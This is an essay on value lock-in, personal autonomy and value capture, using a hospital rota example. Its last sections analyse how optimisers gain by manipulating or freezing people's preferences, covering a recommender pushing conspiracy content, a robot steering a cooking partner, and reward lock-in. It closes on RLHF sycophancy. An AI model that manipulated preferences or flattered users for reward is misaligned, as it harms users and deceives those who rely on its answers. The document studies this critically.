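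Some philosophers deny that values can be mistaken, as Gabriel and Ghazavi acknowledge, but the argument doesn't depend on their being mistaken. Ana's request for nights was not an error in January, but by June it no longer fitted her life. The worry that later values may be worse is harder to answer. Two of the three tests in *ProgressGym* give more credit for resembling the values of later centuries, which comes close to assuming that later values are better. The argument needs only the weaker claim that some future changes will be corrections. It gives no reason to welcome every change, which matters for the case in favour of entrenchment.

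The premise about recorded values is nearly true by definition, so the dispute is over how often objectives stay fixed. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned of "value-lock", in which technology built on language models preserves older, less inclusive views while social movements change the norms. They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. Developers now replace their models frequently, so the cost of retraining is a weaker reason for concern than it was in 2021.

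New data doesn't necessarily change the objective, though, as the updates in the *MAPLE* rostering test showed. A designer could write an objective that refers to whatever the nurses want this month. That would have helped Ana, but it would still lock in whose wishes count and how much.

A design can make its own revision less likely. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe how the open boulevards in Baron Haussmann's rebuilding of Paris made it easier to move troops and harder to protest, so the design worked against people who might have demanded a different one. Something similar happens on a small scale in the ward. When the manager refuses every swap, nurses get no experience of other arrangements, and when Ben stops asking for Sundays, there is no longer a record of the unmet demand.

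Systems do not always entrench the values they serve. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* models an AI that makes cooperation credible but also gives selfish people a material advantage. Conditional cooperators, whose preferences created the demand for the AI, become a smaller share of the population, and in populations that started out mixed, use of the AI eventually falls to zero. Qiu and colleagues, who looked for shrinking diversity in real conversations with language models, also found that diversity sometimes rose.

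These results are a reason not to predict lock-in confidently, but they support the premise as worded. The cooperative AI changes what people want even though nobody argued for the change, so its designers would be wrong to interpret the outcome as a considered rejection of cooperation. We can learn which way a particular system shifts people's preferences only by observing its effects.

An established system can become harder to leave over time. *Path dependence*, an encyclopedia article, explains that new railway lines have nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connect to, even where engineers preferred another. Converting a railway later means paying for the work and persuading neighbouring railways to convert too. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that using AI to speed up research within existing frameworks makes those frameworks more productive and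 therefore harder to abandon. MacAskill describes a political version, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40.

Some costs of changing a system can also fall over time. In the typewriter story, retraining typists became more expensive while building a machine with a different keyboard became cheaper. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* calls MacAskill's general claim that early plasticity gives way to later rigidity contentious. In software, changing 0.8 to 0.7 takes a few keystrokes in any year, but the change increasingly disrupts what people have arranged around the number, such as childcare, second jobs, budgets and ten years of comparable scores. The premise that change gets harder over time is the least secure as a general law, but it is plausible for systems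 that people have to plan their lives around.

### Why some values should be hard to change

The most serious objection to this argument is that making rules easy to revise also harms some people. A right protects a minority only if the majority cannot remove it when it becomes inconvenient. In the redistribution games, players who lost the vote could protect themselves only by stopping their contributions.

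An objective that is easy to revise is also easy for a few people to turn to their own ends. People who have time to attend meetings, know how the formula works or have influence with the manager are the ones who get revisions made. Suppose a director needs better staffing figures before an inspection and cuts the weight on nurses' preferences from 0.2 to 0.1 for one month. If one person can do that quickly and quietly, the nurses would be safer with a formula that nobody could change. Like anyone who took a job because of its hours, they also need some stability to plan their lives.

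Anyone in power could argue for entrenching their values because something worse might replace them. MacAskill gives the example of a supporter of democracy who wants to prevent a later fascist takeover, and adds that a fascist could reason the same way about democracy. The argument therefore can't show which values deserve to be entrenched.

Entrenchment doesn't prevent capture either. If the director's change goes through just before the hospital freezes the formula, the captured version becomes permanent. A procedure that makes changes slow and public, and requires the consent of the people who will have to live with them, protects the nurses. A hospital could set a minimum rest between shifts that only a large majority of staff can alter, and let staff change the formula's weights once a year by an ordinary vote.

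This makes the means of revision harder to change than the results. MacAskill takes a similar view in a passage that *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes. If lock-in is coming anyway, he would rather it favoured open-minded and morally exploratory values, but he thinks it would be better still to remove the risk altogether. No procedure is neutral. A two-thirds majority rule, for example, favours whatever is already in place. But people who can still use the procedure can also use it to change the procedure itself.

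Automation complicates the comparison with constitutions. People can change how a constitution is applied without changing its text, because judges retire and their successors read the same words differently. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how a future power might prevent this. It would train an artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across different domains, to enforce a constitution. It would then store copies of the AI in several places and reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. A roster optimiser is much simpler, but it also applies its weights literally every month. A degree of entrenchment that works well when people interpret the rules may be excessive when a program applies them exactly.

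### A test for when lock-in is a fault

The argument against lock-in and the case for entrenchment are compatible if lock-in is a fault only in some circumstances. To identify those circumstances, it helps to ask who chose the values, who bears the consequences, and whether the people bound by the values can reopen the choice.

The smoker chose his own restriction, bears it himself and can get around it, so there is little to object to. The main doubt is whether he speaks for the man he will be in twenty years, and an expiry date would ease that doubt. Most of the people bound by a bill of rights were not alive to choose it. Thomas Jefferson thought this decisive, and wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. The usual answer is that later generations can amend a constitution, and that rights such as free speech protect their ability to argue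 for changes. That answer is weaker where the threshold for amendment is too high to reach in practice.

The ten-year-old rota fails on every count because the manager chose the weights, the nurses and patients are affected by them, and neither group can have them reconsidered. A complaints form would not be enough if it went to a manager whose budget depended on the score.

Being able to reopen a choice matters most, because people can then correct a bad choice or an unfair burden. Reopening should be easier the further the people who choose are from the people who bear the effects. Patients and future nurses can't easily reopen a choice themselves, so someone has to be able to do it for them.

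Designers might answer, following Liebowitz and Margolis, that they did their best with what they knew and that later regret doesn't show they made a mistake. This is a fair defence of the original weights, because nobody in January could have known that Ana would need her nights free by June. But anyone could have known that some nurse's life would change during the year, and the designers could have provided a way to revise the objective from the start, so leaving it out was an avoidable mistake.

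## What participants need in order to be autonomous

A nurse who can reopen a decision about her rota still has to work out what she wants from it. That takes personal autonomy, and philosophers disagree about what it consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes personal autonomy from freedom and from moral autonomy, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), a review of the debate, reports that the philosopher Joel Feinberg found four related meanings in the word "autonomy": the ability to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, an ideal of character, and the right to decide for oneself. A nurse may have both the ability and the right to plan her working life while the rota leaves her no control over it.

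### Standing behind one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some other desire. Frankfurt describes an addict who wants the drug but also wants to resist it, and who wants his desire to resist to win. When he gives in, he acts on a desire he did not want to act on. Another addict is happy with his addiction. A third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which of his desires wins.

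Frankfurt holds that a person with free will is "free to want what he wants to want" (quoted in teaching notes from the University of Notre Dame). The wanton is not free in this sense either, because he has no wishes about which desires to have (Pomona College's notes on the same paper).

On this account, a system respects people when it serves the desires they endorse. Suppose a nurse keeps accepting overtime because the money is hard to refuse, though she is exhausted and wishes she would stop. An app would violate her autonomy if it sent her offers at the hour when she usually gives in, but would respect it if it blocked offers at her request. The shifts she accepts show only which desire she acted on, so a program that learns from them can't distinguish her from a colleague who is glad to work overtime.

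Why should a desire about a desire have more authority than any other? If it needs backing from a third-order desire, that one needs backing too, and so on without end. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) sorts theories of this kind by their answer into structural theories, such as Frankfurt's, which are based on how a person's attitudes fit together now, and procedural theories, which are based on how the person came to hold them. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's later articles emphasize identifying wholeheartedly with some of one's attitudes rather than others. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) still built on people's ability to approve or disapprove of their own motives.

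Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, agreed that autonomous people identify with what motivates them, but added conditions on how they come to do so. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Autonomy, ethical*, this process must be free of manipulation, coercion, unacceptable social conditioning and internal obstacles such as psychological disturbance. The theory places no limit on what people may value. A nurse who believes in doing whatever management asks can be autonomous, unless she believes it because her manager falsely told her that all the other nurses had agreed to do the same.

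It is difficult to say which conditioning is unacceptable without assuming the answer. Vice (1999) argues in *Personal Autonomy* that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions but are clearly not autonomous.

### How a desire came about

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) treats how a person came to have her desires as central to her autonomy. Roughly, a desire is her own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect without obstruction or self-deception. In later work, Christman asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire after thinking about where it came from.

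Suppose a ward manager spends two years telling new nurses that swapping shifts endangers patients, and one of them stops wanting to swap. Her reluctance is not autonomous if she would reject it on learning that swaps were safe and that the manager was protecting the ward's score, but it is autonomous if she would still keep it because she has come to like a predictable week. A system that respects autonomy in this sense has to let people find out how it has influenced them, for example by keeping a record, open to staff, of what it showed each person and why.

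Christman's test is better than looking only at a person's present attitudes, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can observe what a person would have resisted, and a person who looks back to judge an influence has been partly shaped by it.

### Options and independence

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that autonomy depends on a person's situation as well as their mind. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, summarises Raz's view of an autonomous life as one that the person has shaped to a significant extent. Raz thought this requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

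Joseph Raz illustrated the need for options with two stories. In the first, a man falls into a pit and lives there for the rest of his life with enough to eat. He can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear, but nothing more important. In the second, a woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Everything she does matters enormously, and she has no time to think about anything but survival. Both make choices all day, but neither is autonomous. Even a refined measure of how many options people have is therefore incomplete unless it also considers what those options are about.

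A rota system could produce either situation. Nurses who can choose from thirty break times but have no say over night shifts are in something like the pit. A nurse who might lose her flat every time she refuses a shift is closer to the woman on the island. Under the independence condition, a manager who threatens or tricks nurses into a choice also violates their autonomy, even if they might have made that choice anyway.

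In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that the standard should be the best set of options for a person rather than an adequate one. He thinks either standard demands more than people usually suppose, and he sees no plausible case for giving everyone what it requires. Unlike Raz, he also thinks some people need bad options, meaning options that are immoral in some respect. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* likewise argues that Raz's dismissal of bad options is too strong. Wall adds that an environment that supports autonomy is partly conservative, which puts it in tension with markets and technologies that keep removing old options. If he is right, a hospital that redesigned its rota system every few months could harm autonomy too.

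A designer might respond by telling the optimiser to maximise people's options, but *Against the Right to Die*, an essay on medical ethics, explains why this is not the same as respecting autonomy. Someone who values a patient's autonomy can make it a goal to increase the patient's effective options. They can also treat autonomy as a limit on their own conduct, and refuse to reach a decision without sharing their reasons with the patient. An optimiser given the goal might move Ana to day shifts without asking her, because days leave her more options. A hospital that accepted the limit would have to talk to her first.

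### Depending on other people

Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that people learn to govern themselves from others and continue to need others to do it. Some of these accounts treat good relationships only as a cause of autonomy, while others make a person's social position part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, in *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), argued that a person is not autonomous if others have the power to overrule her, even if she is content and they never use it. Andrea Westlund, in *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2003), argued that a person who always defers to someone else governs herself only if she is ready to answer for her deference when others question it.

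By these standards, nurses need to be able to compare their rotas, ask the manager for reasons, and object without fear. An app that dealt with each nurse separately and hid everyone else's shifts would undermine all three, even if every nurse liked her own schedule.

Serene Khader's *The Feminist Case against Relational Autonomy* (2020) raises a serious objection to the stronger versions of this view. If good social conditions are part of autonomy, then oppressed people are not autonomous, and others have an excuse to overrule them for their own good. The objection has less force against requiring designers to provide those conditions. One can require a hospital to give nurses a proper hearing without concluding that nurses who lack one can't judge for themselves.

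### Skill and values in one line of work

A person can lose autonomy at work and keep it everywhere else. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) studied this domain-specific autonomy in *Autonomy by Design*, focusing on people who use AI to help them make decisions. They divide it into skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgments in the field, and authentic value formation, the ability to form values in that field that are really one's own. They propose that for values to be authentic, people must at least be able to become aware that their values have shifted, because otherwise they cannot judge whether the shift fits their other commitments.

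Competence depends partly on knowing when to doubt a tool. Radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing has spoiled a scan, but AI systems often give no such sign of error. People can also lose skills when they rely on a tool. Financial professionals told one researcher that as they relied more on decision support, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do the work unaided. Students who used an AI tool to comment on each other's work made more specific suggestions, then wrote shorter and more generic comments after the tool was removed. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that the student experiment was too short to show a loss of skill.

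One medical experiment cited on authenticity had people classify images with help from a biased AI. They went on making more errors than others after the researchers took the AI away. In another experiment, people wrote about social media with a language model that favoured one side, and many then gave opinions that leaned the same way. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, compared with 30% when it didn't.

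This evidence is stronger on competence than on values. A doctor would want to correct a habit of misreading images, and the image experiment included only one task without the AI. The writing experiment comes closer to testing values, though an opinion given soon afterwards may not last. Both experiments show that people can take on a system's leanings without knowing it, which would be enough to make the proposed condition fail.

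Doctors who use NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient is addicted to opioids, can lack autonomy even if they are skilled and have values of their own. Those who prescribe more than the system advises are labelled overprescribers and may lose their licences, so in Raz's terms they lack independence. Buijsman and colleagues attribute this harm to the role the system has been given, not to the doctors' dealings with the software.

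Their main remedy is to give people complete tasks of their own rather than have them correct an AI. In one trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI read the images separately, and either could send a patient for more tests. The hospital found more cancers with less work, and the radiologists kept practising their skill. Similarly, a ward could ask a senior nurse to draft part of the rota before seeing the program's version. Some skills are not worth this trouble to preserve. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who can no longer code unaided may still be better off overall, and they worry much more about people losing control over decisions and values.

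### Nudges that adapt to each person

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in *Nudge* (2008), defined a nudge as a feature of the way choices are presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers. Thaler and Sunstein argued that the food has to go in some order and no order is neutral, so the cafeteria may as well choose the one that leaves customers better off by their own standards. Anyone who wants cake can still take it.

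Suppose the ward's request form comes with eleven hours' rest between shifts already ticked, and nurses can untick it. They keep all their options, and most would probably approve of the default if they thought about it. But the default works largely because they don't think about it, which is a difficulty for any account of autonomy on which it matters how a choice came about. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch argues that even the best nudges are in tension with autonomy, but that this alone does not settle the moral status of a particular nudge.

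Karen Yeung's *Hypernudge* (2017) objects to data-driven nudges, which track how each person responds and keep adjusting what that person sees. An adaptive request form might learn that Ben agrees to work Sundays when it asks him late on a Thursday, and that another nurse agrees when the message mentions tired colleagues.

Thaler and Sunstein's defence does not apply well to this form. Any form needs some layout, but the layout does not have to be tuned to Ben's weak moments. Refusing may still take one click, but the system is designed to find the moment when he is least likely to click. Everyone in a cafeteria can see where the fruit is and complain about it, whereas nurses who each see a different form may never discover that they share a complaint. But personalisation can also help people do what they have decided to do, as a requested reminder does, so adapting to the individual cannot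 be the whole problem.

### Wanting only what one can have

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gave the standard account of adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberate efforts to change one's own character, such as a Stoic's training in wanting less, because the fox's preference changes through a process it neither chose nor noticed. He asked why we should judge whether a society is just by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants have shrunk to fit what people were allowed.

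Ben, who stopped asking for Sundays off, may be a case of this. If he is now content, he passes Frankfurt's test, because he doesn't resist the desire he acts on. Isaiah Berlin had described the danger years earlier as a retreat to an "inner citadel". If freedom only meant that nothing blocks one's desires, a prisoner could become free by no longer wanting to leave. Raz's account handles Ben's case better, because on that account the lack of any real option of a free Sunday counts against his autonomy, whatever he felt about it.

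Elster suggested that a want cannot be the product of necessity if the person was free to do otherwise. The manager could therefore give Ben several Sundays off and ask him again. If he wants more of them, he had probably resigned himself to working Sundays. If he doesn't, his answer is harder to interpret. After a year of working Sundays, he may have joined a choir that meets on his free Tuesdays, and so have good reasons for a preference that began as resignation.

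Telling Ben that his contentment is false would be condescending, and it would be wrong to assign him Sundays off against his will. Restoring the option avoids both problems, because he loses nothing if he really has changed his mind.

### Value capture

Ben's preferences shrank because he lacked an option. People can also take on narrower values when they have plenty of options and everything is going well. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who planned a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbit step-counters. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's target. They had a number for their steps but none for art or friendship, and Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more.

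He calls this value capture and gives it three conditions. A person has rich or still-developing values. The person's surroundings present an explicit version of some value, usually simplified and often numerical. The person does not modify that version, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life. Someone who counts steps for a few months and then asks whether she feels better is not captured, because she still reasons from her fuller idea of health.

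Nguyen's main example comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a book by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder about the law school rankings in *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, applicants read about schools, visited them and asked people about them. The schools had different aims, such as legal research, corporate practice or serving a local community, so choosing one made applicants think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most applicants assumed the highest-ranked school was the best. The ranking depends mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment. Schools that kept an unusual mission fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants, and most schools gave up their unusual missions.

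The schools and the applicants changed for different reasons. Administrators had to chase the ranking whatever they personally valued, so bad incentives may be enough to explain why the schools changed. Some applicants also had a practical reason to care, because employers look at rankings. But Espeland and Sauder found that most applicants seemed to care about the ranking for its own sake. The exact share is uncertain because they studied applicants' online discussions, where people preoccupied with rankings may be overrepresented.

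Value capture can occur without changing what people say they value. In what Nguyen calls application capture, a scholar still sincerely says that she cares about truth, but she judges each of her articles by how often others cite it. Researchers who surveyed her about her values would not detect the capture.

Nguyen uses himself as an example in *What's Lost When We Trade Play For Metrics And Optimization*, an excerpt from his 2026 book *The Score*. He recalls entering philosophy because of large questions about meaning and beauty, then learning of two websites that rank departments and journals. The sites had no official authority, but he spent years writing narrow technical articles to move up the lists. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he says he ended up writing philosophy he hated. The book also describes a pastor whose church ranked its clergy by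 monthly baptisms, and who found himself thinking less about his congregation's long-term spiritual growth.

### Why crisp measures win

Large organisations need information that people can use without knowing where it came from. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. English land was once measured in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only local people could say how big it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant office can add acres up, but an official learns less from them about what the land is worth to a family. Like acres, grades, rankings and rota scores leave out local detail because including it would make them much less useful to the organisation.

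That explains why organisations use such measures. Nguyen's explanation of why people come to care about them is partly psychological. People tend to believe what they find easy to take in, and numbers are very easy to take in. Numbers also make decisions easy to defend. An applicant can justify choosing the school ranked ninth over the one ranked fourteenth in a sentence, but might need much longer to explain why the fourteenth felt right. Finally, clear targets are a relief. People enjoy games partly because they know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing, and they can get some of that pleasure from metrics in ordinary life.

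None of this makes the measure accurate. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode on the book, reports that Nguyen's own screen time once rose sharply because he was reading two translations of Kant on a tablet. The device counted that time the same way it would have counted time spent on mindless videos.

### The captured person who approves

At first, the ward manager protected the score because the directors compare wards. Suppose that after three years the manager believes that a good ward is one with a high score. The manager refuses a swap that would help two nurses without making patients worse off, is untroubled by the refusal, and does not wish to want anything else.

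The manager passes Frankfurt's test, because they act on the desire they want to act on. Nguyen argues more generally that captured people can be wholehearted, energetic and fully identified with their work. Their values have been simplified, but they have no inner conflict. Dworkin's extra conditions may not reveal a problem either, since nobody lied to the manager or forced the belief on anyone. People often choose capture knowingly, as when they buy a step counter to motivate themselves.

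Endorsement fails as a test of whether the value is the manager's own, because the manager now uses the score to decide what is worth endorsing. If the directors had ranked wards by sick leave or by patients' ratings of the food, the manager would probably have come to endorse that measure just as sincerely.

A defender of Frankfurt could agree that something is wrong but deny that it concerns autonomy. A preprint of Nguyen's paper describes capture as outsourcing a central part of one's autonomy, but in the published version he says he is undecided about that argument, because critics have shown how much even the most autonomous people owe to others. His main argument is that people who adjust their values in the light of experience end up with values that suit them, whereas a captured person lives by values designed for somebody else's record-keeping. He compares capture to accepting a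 software licence, where the user consents to the whole package but controls none of the details.

But if autonomy includes forming one's own values, the manager has lost some of it, because they chose once and then stopped forming values in this part of life. Their autonomy depends on whether experience can still change their mind. If two years of good scores and miserable nurses would never make the manager question the score, their endorsement of it is very weak evidence that they are autonomous.

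### Three replies to the charge of capture

Shared measures let many people work together, and Nguyen agrees that some goals, such as cutting emissions and raising vaccination rates, are worth the loss of detail. The 99% Invisible episode describes how counting arrests and solved cases in New York's police precincts at first exposed corruption and bias. Later, officers learned to improve the figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes. A hospital needs a coverage score to spot a dangerously short-staffed ward, so the manager has a good reason to use it. But coordination rarely requires anyone to believe that the score is what makes a ward good.

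People learn what to care about from parents, friends and colleagues, so a theory that disqualified every borrowed value would leave nobody autonomous. Nguyen answers that people usually alter the values they borrow. A friend taught him to love jazz, and he thinks she would have been disappointed if ten years later he had loved it in exactly the way she did. But people can't adjust how a step-counter counts or how a magazine weighs its rankings. A score can still lead someone to a richer value. The difficulty grades in rock climbing made Nguyen concentrate on how he moved, and he came to enjoy graceful movement for its own sake only because he had first been trying to reach the next grade.

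The reply I find hardest to dismiss is that a person may reflect on a supplied value and keep it.

Suppose a retired man thinks carefully about why he exercises, considers other goals, and decides that he wants to walk ten thousand steps a day. Nguyen's definition depends on whether the value dominates in unmodified form, so the man might still count as captured. That seems too strict. If he could have changed the target and would drop it when his knees began to hurt, keeping it unchanged does not reduce his autonomy.

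Nguyen's distinction between a goal and a purpose, in Tanner Humanities Center's *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, is a useful way to tell the difference. When friends play cards, each player's goal is to win, but their purpose is to have fun. The retired man can say what his steps are for and notice when they stop serving that purpose, but the ward manager no longer has a purpose apart from the score.

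### When a group governs itself

Collective self-government means that the members of a group make their shared rules through a procedure in which they all have a say. Some members can still lose control over important parts of their own lives, so collective self-government doesn't guarantee individual autonomy.

Suppose the ward's 24 nurses discard the optimiser's weights and decide for themselves. After a long and fair discussion, 17 vote to share night shifts equally and seven vote against, including Ana, who has a baby at home. The nurses have governed themselves as a group, but Ana now has to work nights she cannot manage. If the hospital exempts her, it protects her autonomy but overrides a decision her colleagues were entitled to make, and they have to cover her nights. If it exempts everyone who objects, the nurses can no longer settle the question by voting.

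A group's decision can also narrow its members' values without outvoting anyone. Nguyen calls this value swamping, and illustrates it with a slightly fictionalised campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The staff took part willingly and set targets of 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of color. He would have liked to press for creativity and a variety of intellectual interests as well, but nobody could track those from year to year, so the targets left them out. If members then let the targets govern their own judgment of good work, they have lost something, even though they helped to set them.

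Nguyen proposes setting different values at different scales, much as a federal country leaves some laws to its states and towns. The nurses could vote on how many people each night shift needs and how to share the burden, and let each nurse decide which duties at home make a night shift impossible. This would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because somebody has to cover the shifts that others decline.

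It also isn't enough to say that Ana accepted the vote by staying. As the 99% Invisible episode points out, a player who dislikes a game's scoring can quit without consequence, but a worker who walks away from her employer's targets may lose her income.

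## How an optimiser can gain by changing or freezing preferences

Ben stopped asking for Sundays off after months of refusals, and the ward's score rose, although nobody had planned this. Under some objectives, the highest-scoring policy is to cause changes like Ben's, and under others it is to keep people's preferences from changing at all. Either can happen without a designer intending it. The result depends largely on whether the score is based on the preferences a person has now, had at the start, or will have at the end.

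### Adding preferences that change

The basic sequential decision model has one reward function, which always gives the same score to the same action in the same situation. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a dynamic-reward model, which adds a set of states of mind that a person could be in. Each state of mind, θ, has its own reward function, r(s, a; θ). An action can change both the situation and the state of mind, with probability

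P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where s′ and θ′ are the situation and state of mind at the next step.

θ covers everything that affects how a person would judge an outcome, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues defined it broadly because current methods of learning what people want can't separate a settled value from hunger or a false belief. A change in θ is therefore not always a change in values.

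A designer could instead treat a person's preferences as part of the situation, s. The model would track them, but the designer would still have to decide which of the person's judgements counts. People have views about how others should treat them in other states of mind. For example, a man on his way to a party may ask a friend to keep his car keys later, whatever he says then. The dynamic-reward model can score the later moment by his earlier or later judgement.

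To say that a system changed someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with a do-nothing policy, under which the system never acts. Preferences change even then, so they compare the probabilities of the different paths that preferences could take. An objective creates an influence incentive if, for every optimal policy π*,

P(θ₁, θ₂, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₁, θ₂, … | do nothing).

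This definition includes harmless influence, so a tutoring program that teaches well has an influence incentive too. It also includes side effects, whereas some earlier definitions counted an incentive only if controlling the person's preferences would itself raise the score. The broader definition makes sense from the participant's side, because a nurse whose wishes have gradually weakened is no better off if the optimiser gained nothing from it.

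The do-nothing baseline is harder to defend. A chatbot can stay silent, but a ward without a rota would not show how nurses' preferences develop naturally, and a handwritten rota would influence them in its own way. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline can be hard to define in practice, and say designers should be more cautious about influence when it is.

### Scoring each moment by current preferences

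In the main example, a recommender can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. At the next step, Bob is a conspiracy theorist if it showed him the content and his original self if it did nothing. By his original preferences, seeing the content is worth -100 and being left alone is worth 10. By his altered preferences, the values are 100 and -100.

His original preferences favour never showing him the content, and his altered ones favour always showing it. This is a case of normative ambiguity, because no policy is best under both sets of preferences.

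Suppose the designer scores each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment:

r(s₁, a₁; θ₁) + r(s₂, a₂; θ₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T; θ_T).

This seems reasonable, since he is the one living through it. Recommenders that maximise clicks over a long period do roughly the same, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. The totals for Bob, who starts as his original self, are:

| Steps counted | Always leave him alone | Always show him the content |
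|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The first exposure gets a reward of −100 because the original Bob judges it, but each later one gets +100 because the altered Bob does. Influencing Bob therefore produces a net gain from the third step onward.

Saying that the recommender did Bob a favour because the altered Bob is more satisfied assumes that satisfaction at different times can be added up, and that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs. The second assumption is especially doubtful if Bob reports the numbers himself. If the original Bob knew that his later self would outweigh him, he could report a loss of 1,000 points instead of 100. The altered Bob could then raise his figure too, and neither would have a reason to stop.

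In another of their examples, the person would rather be left alone both before and after their preferences are altered, so there is no need to decide which preferences to trust. Being left alone scores 5 and being influenced scores 0 under the original preferences, compared with 25 and 20 under the altered ones. Over three steps, leaving the person alone scores 15, but influencing them twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The optimiser gains by making the person score both options higher. A hospital that judged its rotas by nurses' star ratings could gain in the same way from anything that made nurses rate more generously, even if they objected to it both before and after.

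### Scoring everything by initial preferences

An obvious remedy is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start, θ₁, so that changing them earns nothing:

r(s₁, a₁; θ₁) + r(s₂, a₂; θ₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T; θ₁).

The ward's optimiser does this with the January requests. The remedy works for Bob if he starts as his original self, because the best policy is then to leave him alone.

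But suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The best policy is then to show him the content at every step, which earns 100 points each time. If a friend talks him out of his beliefs, the system still scores showing the content at 100 and doing nothing at −100, so it shows him more and he relapses. By the preferences he has when the system shows him the content, he loses 100 points. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

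Their more realistic example is a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, wants, then trains on long simulated conversations to satisfy those wants as fully as possible. If Charlie initially approves of some unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even though he would eventually have questioned them. Ana's case is milder because the rota doesn't adjust to her change of mind but does nothing to reverse it.

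Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking game in which a robot could gain either by changing a person's preferences or by freezing them. The person and the robot make soup together, and each soup needs three onions in the pot and one plate carried to the counter. At the start the person cares only about plates, but they come to like whatever task they do.

With current-preference scoring, the robot gains by blocking the plates until the person starts carrying onions. Each soup needs more onions than plates, so a person who likes onions has more to enjoy. With initial-preference scoring, the robot gains by keeping the person away from the onions, because delivering just one would make them like both tasks equally and start to work differently. The person would lose the chance to find out that they enjoy something else.

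### Why asking again may not help

Designers could periodically collect people's preferences again and retrain the system on them. That would help Ana, whose wishes changed for reasons unrelated to the rota. It may not help Bob, because he will tell the designers to carry on if they ask him while he is a conspiracy theorist.

They might happen to ask him during a recovery, but the system makes recoveries short. Suppose Bob has a 2% chance of being his original self at any step, and the system always pushes him out of that state at the next one. A yearly survey would then have about a 2% chance of reaching him during a recovery. The ward would have a similar problem if it asked Ben again.

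*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on the dynamic-reward model and adds that asking people what they prefer can change their answer. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are identical. A new survey is therefore not a neutral check on how the system has changed people's preferences, and its wording needs as much care as the system's objective.

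### The reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues show that initial-preference scoring can lead an AI system to change people, using an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never gets started. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would then find that he hated the life.

He initially wants to be a poet, so the best policy is to make him one and keep him one. Becoming a poet changes his preferences, and by the new ones he loses 10 points at every step. The assistant gains nothing from this change, but it can't give him the life he first wanted without causing it. The best policy would be the same however large the loss, because his later preferences don't count towards the score.

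### Scoring everything by final preferences

People often understand an experience better afterwards, which is a reason to score the whole period by the preferences they end up with. If θ_end is the state of mind after the last action, the total is

r(s₁, a₁; θ_end) + r(s₂, a₂; θ_end) + … + r(s_T, a_T; θ_end).

This gives the optimiser the most freedom of the three, because a person's earlier objections count only if they still hold them at the end. In Bob's case, influence raises the recommender's score after a single step. If it shows him the content, the altered Bob looks back and gives it 100, compared with 10 from the original Bob if it does nothing.

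Carroll and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. People judge each answer after reading it, when it may already have affected them. Training can therefore reward a model for flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out unwelcome facts, as well as for being right.

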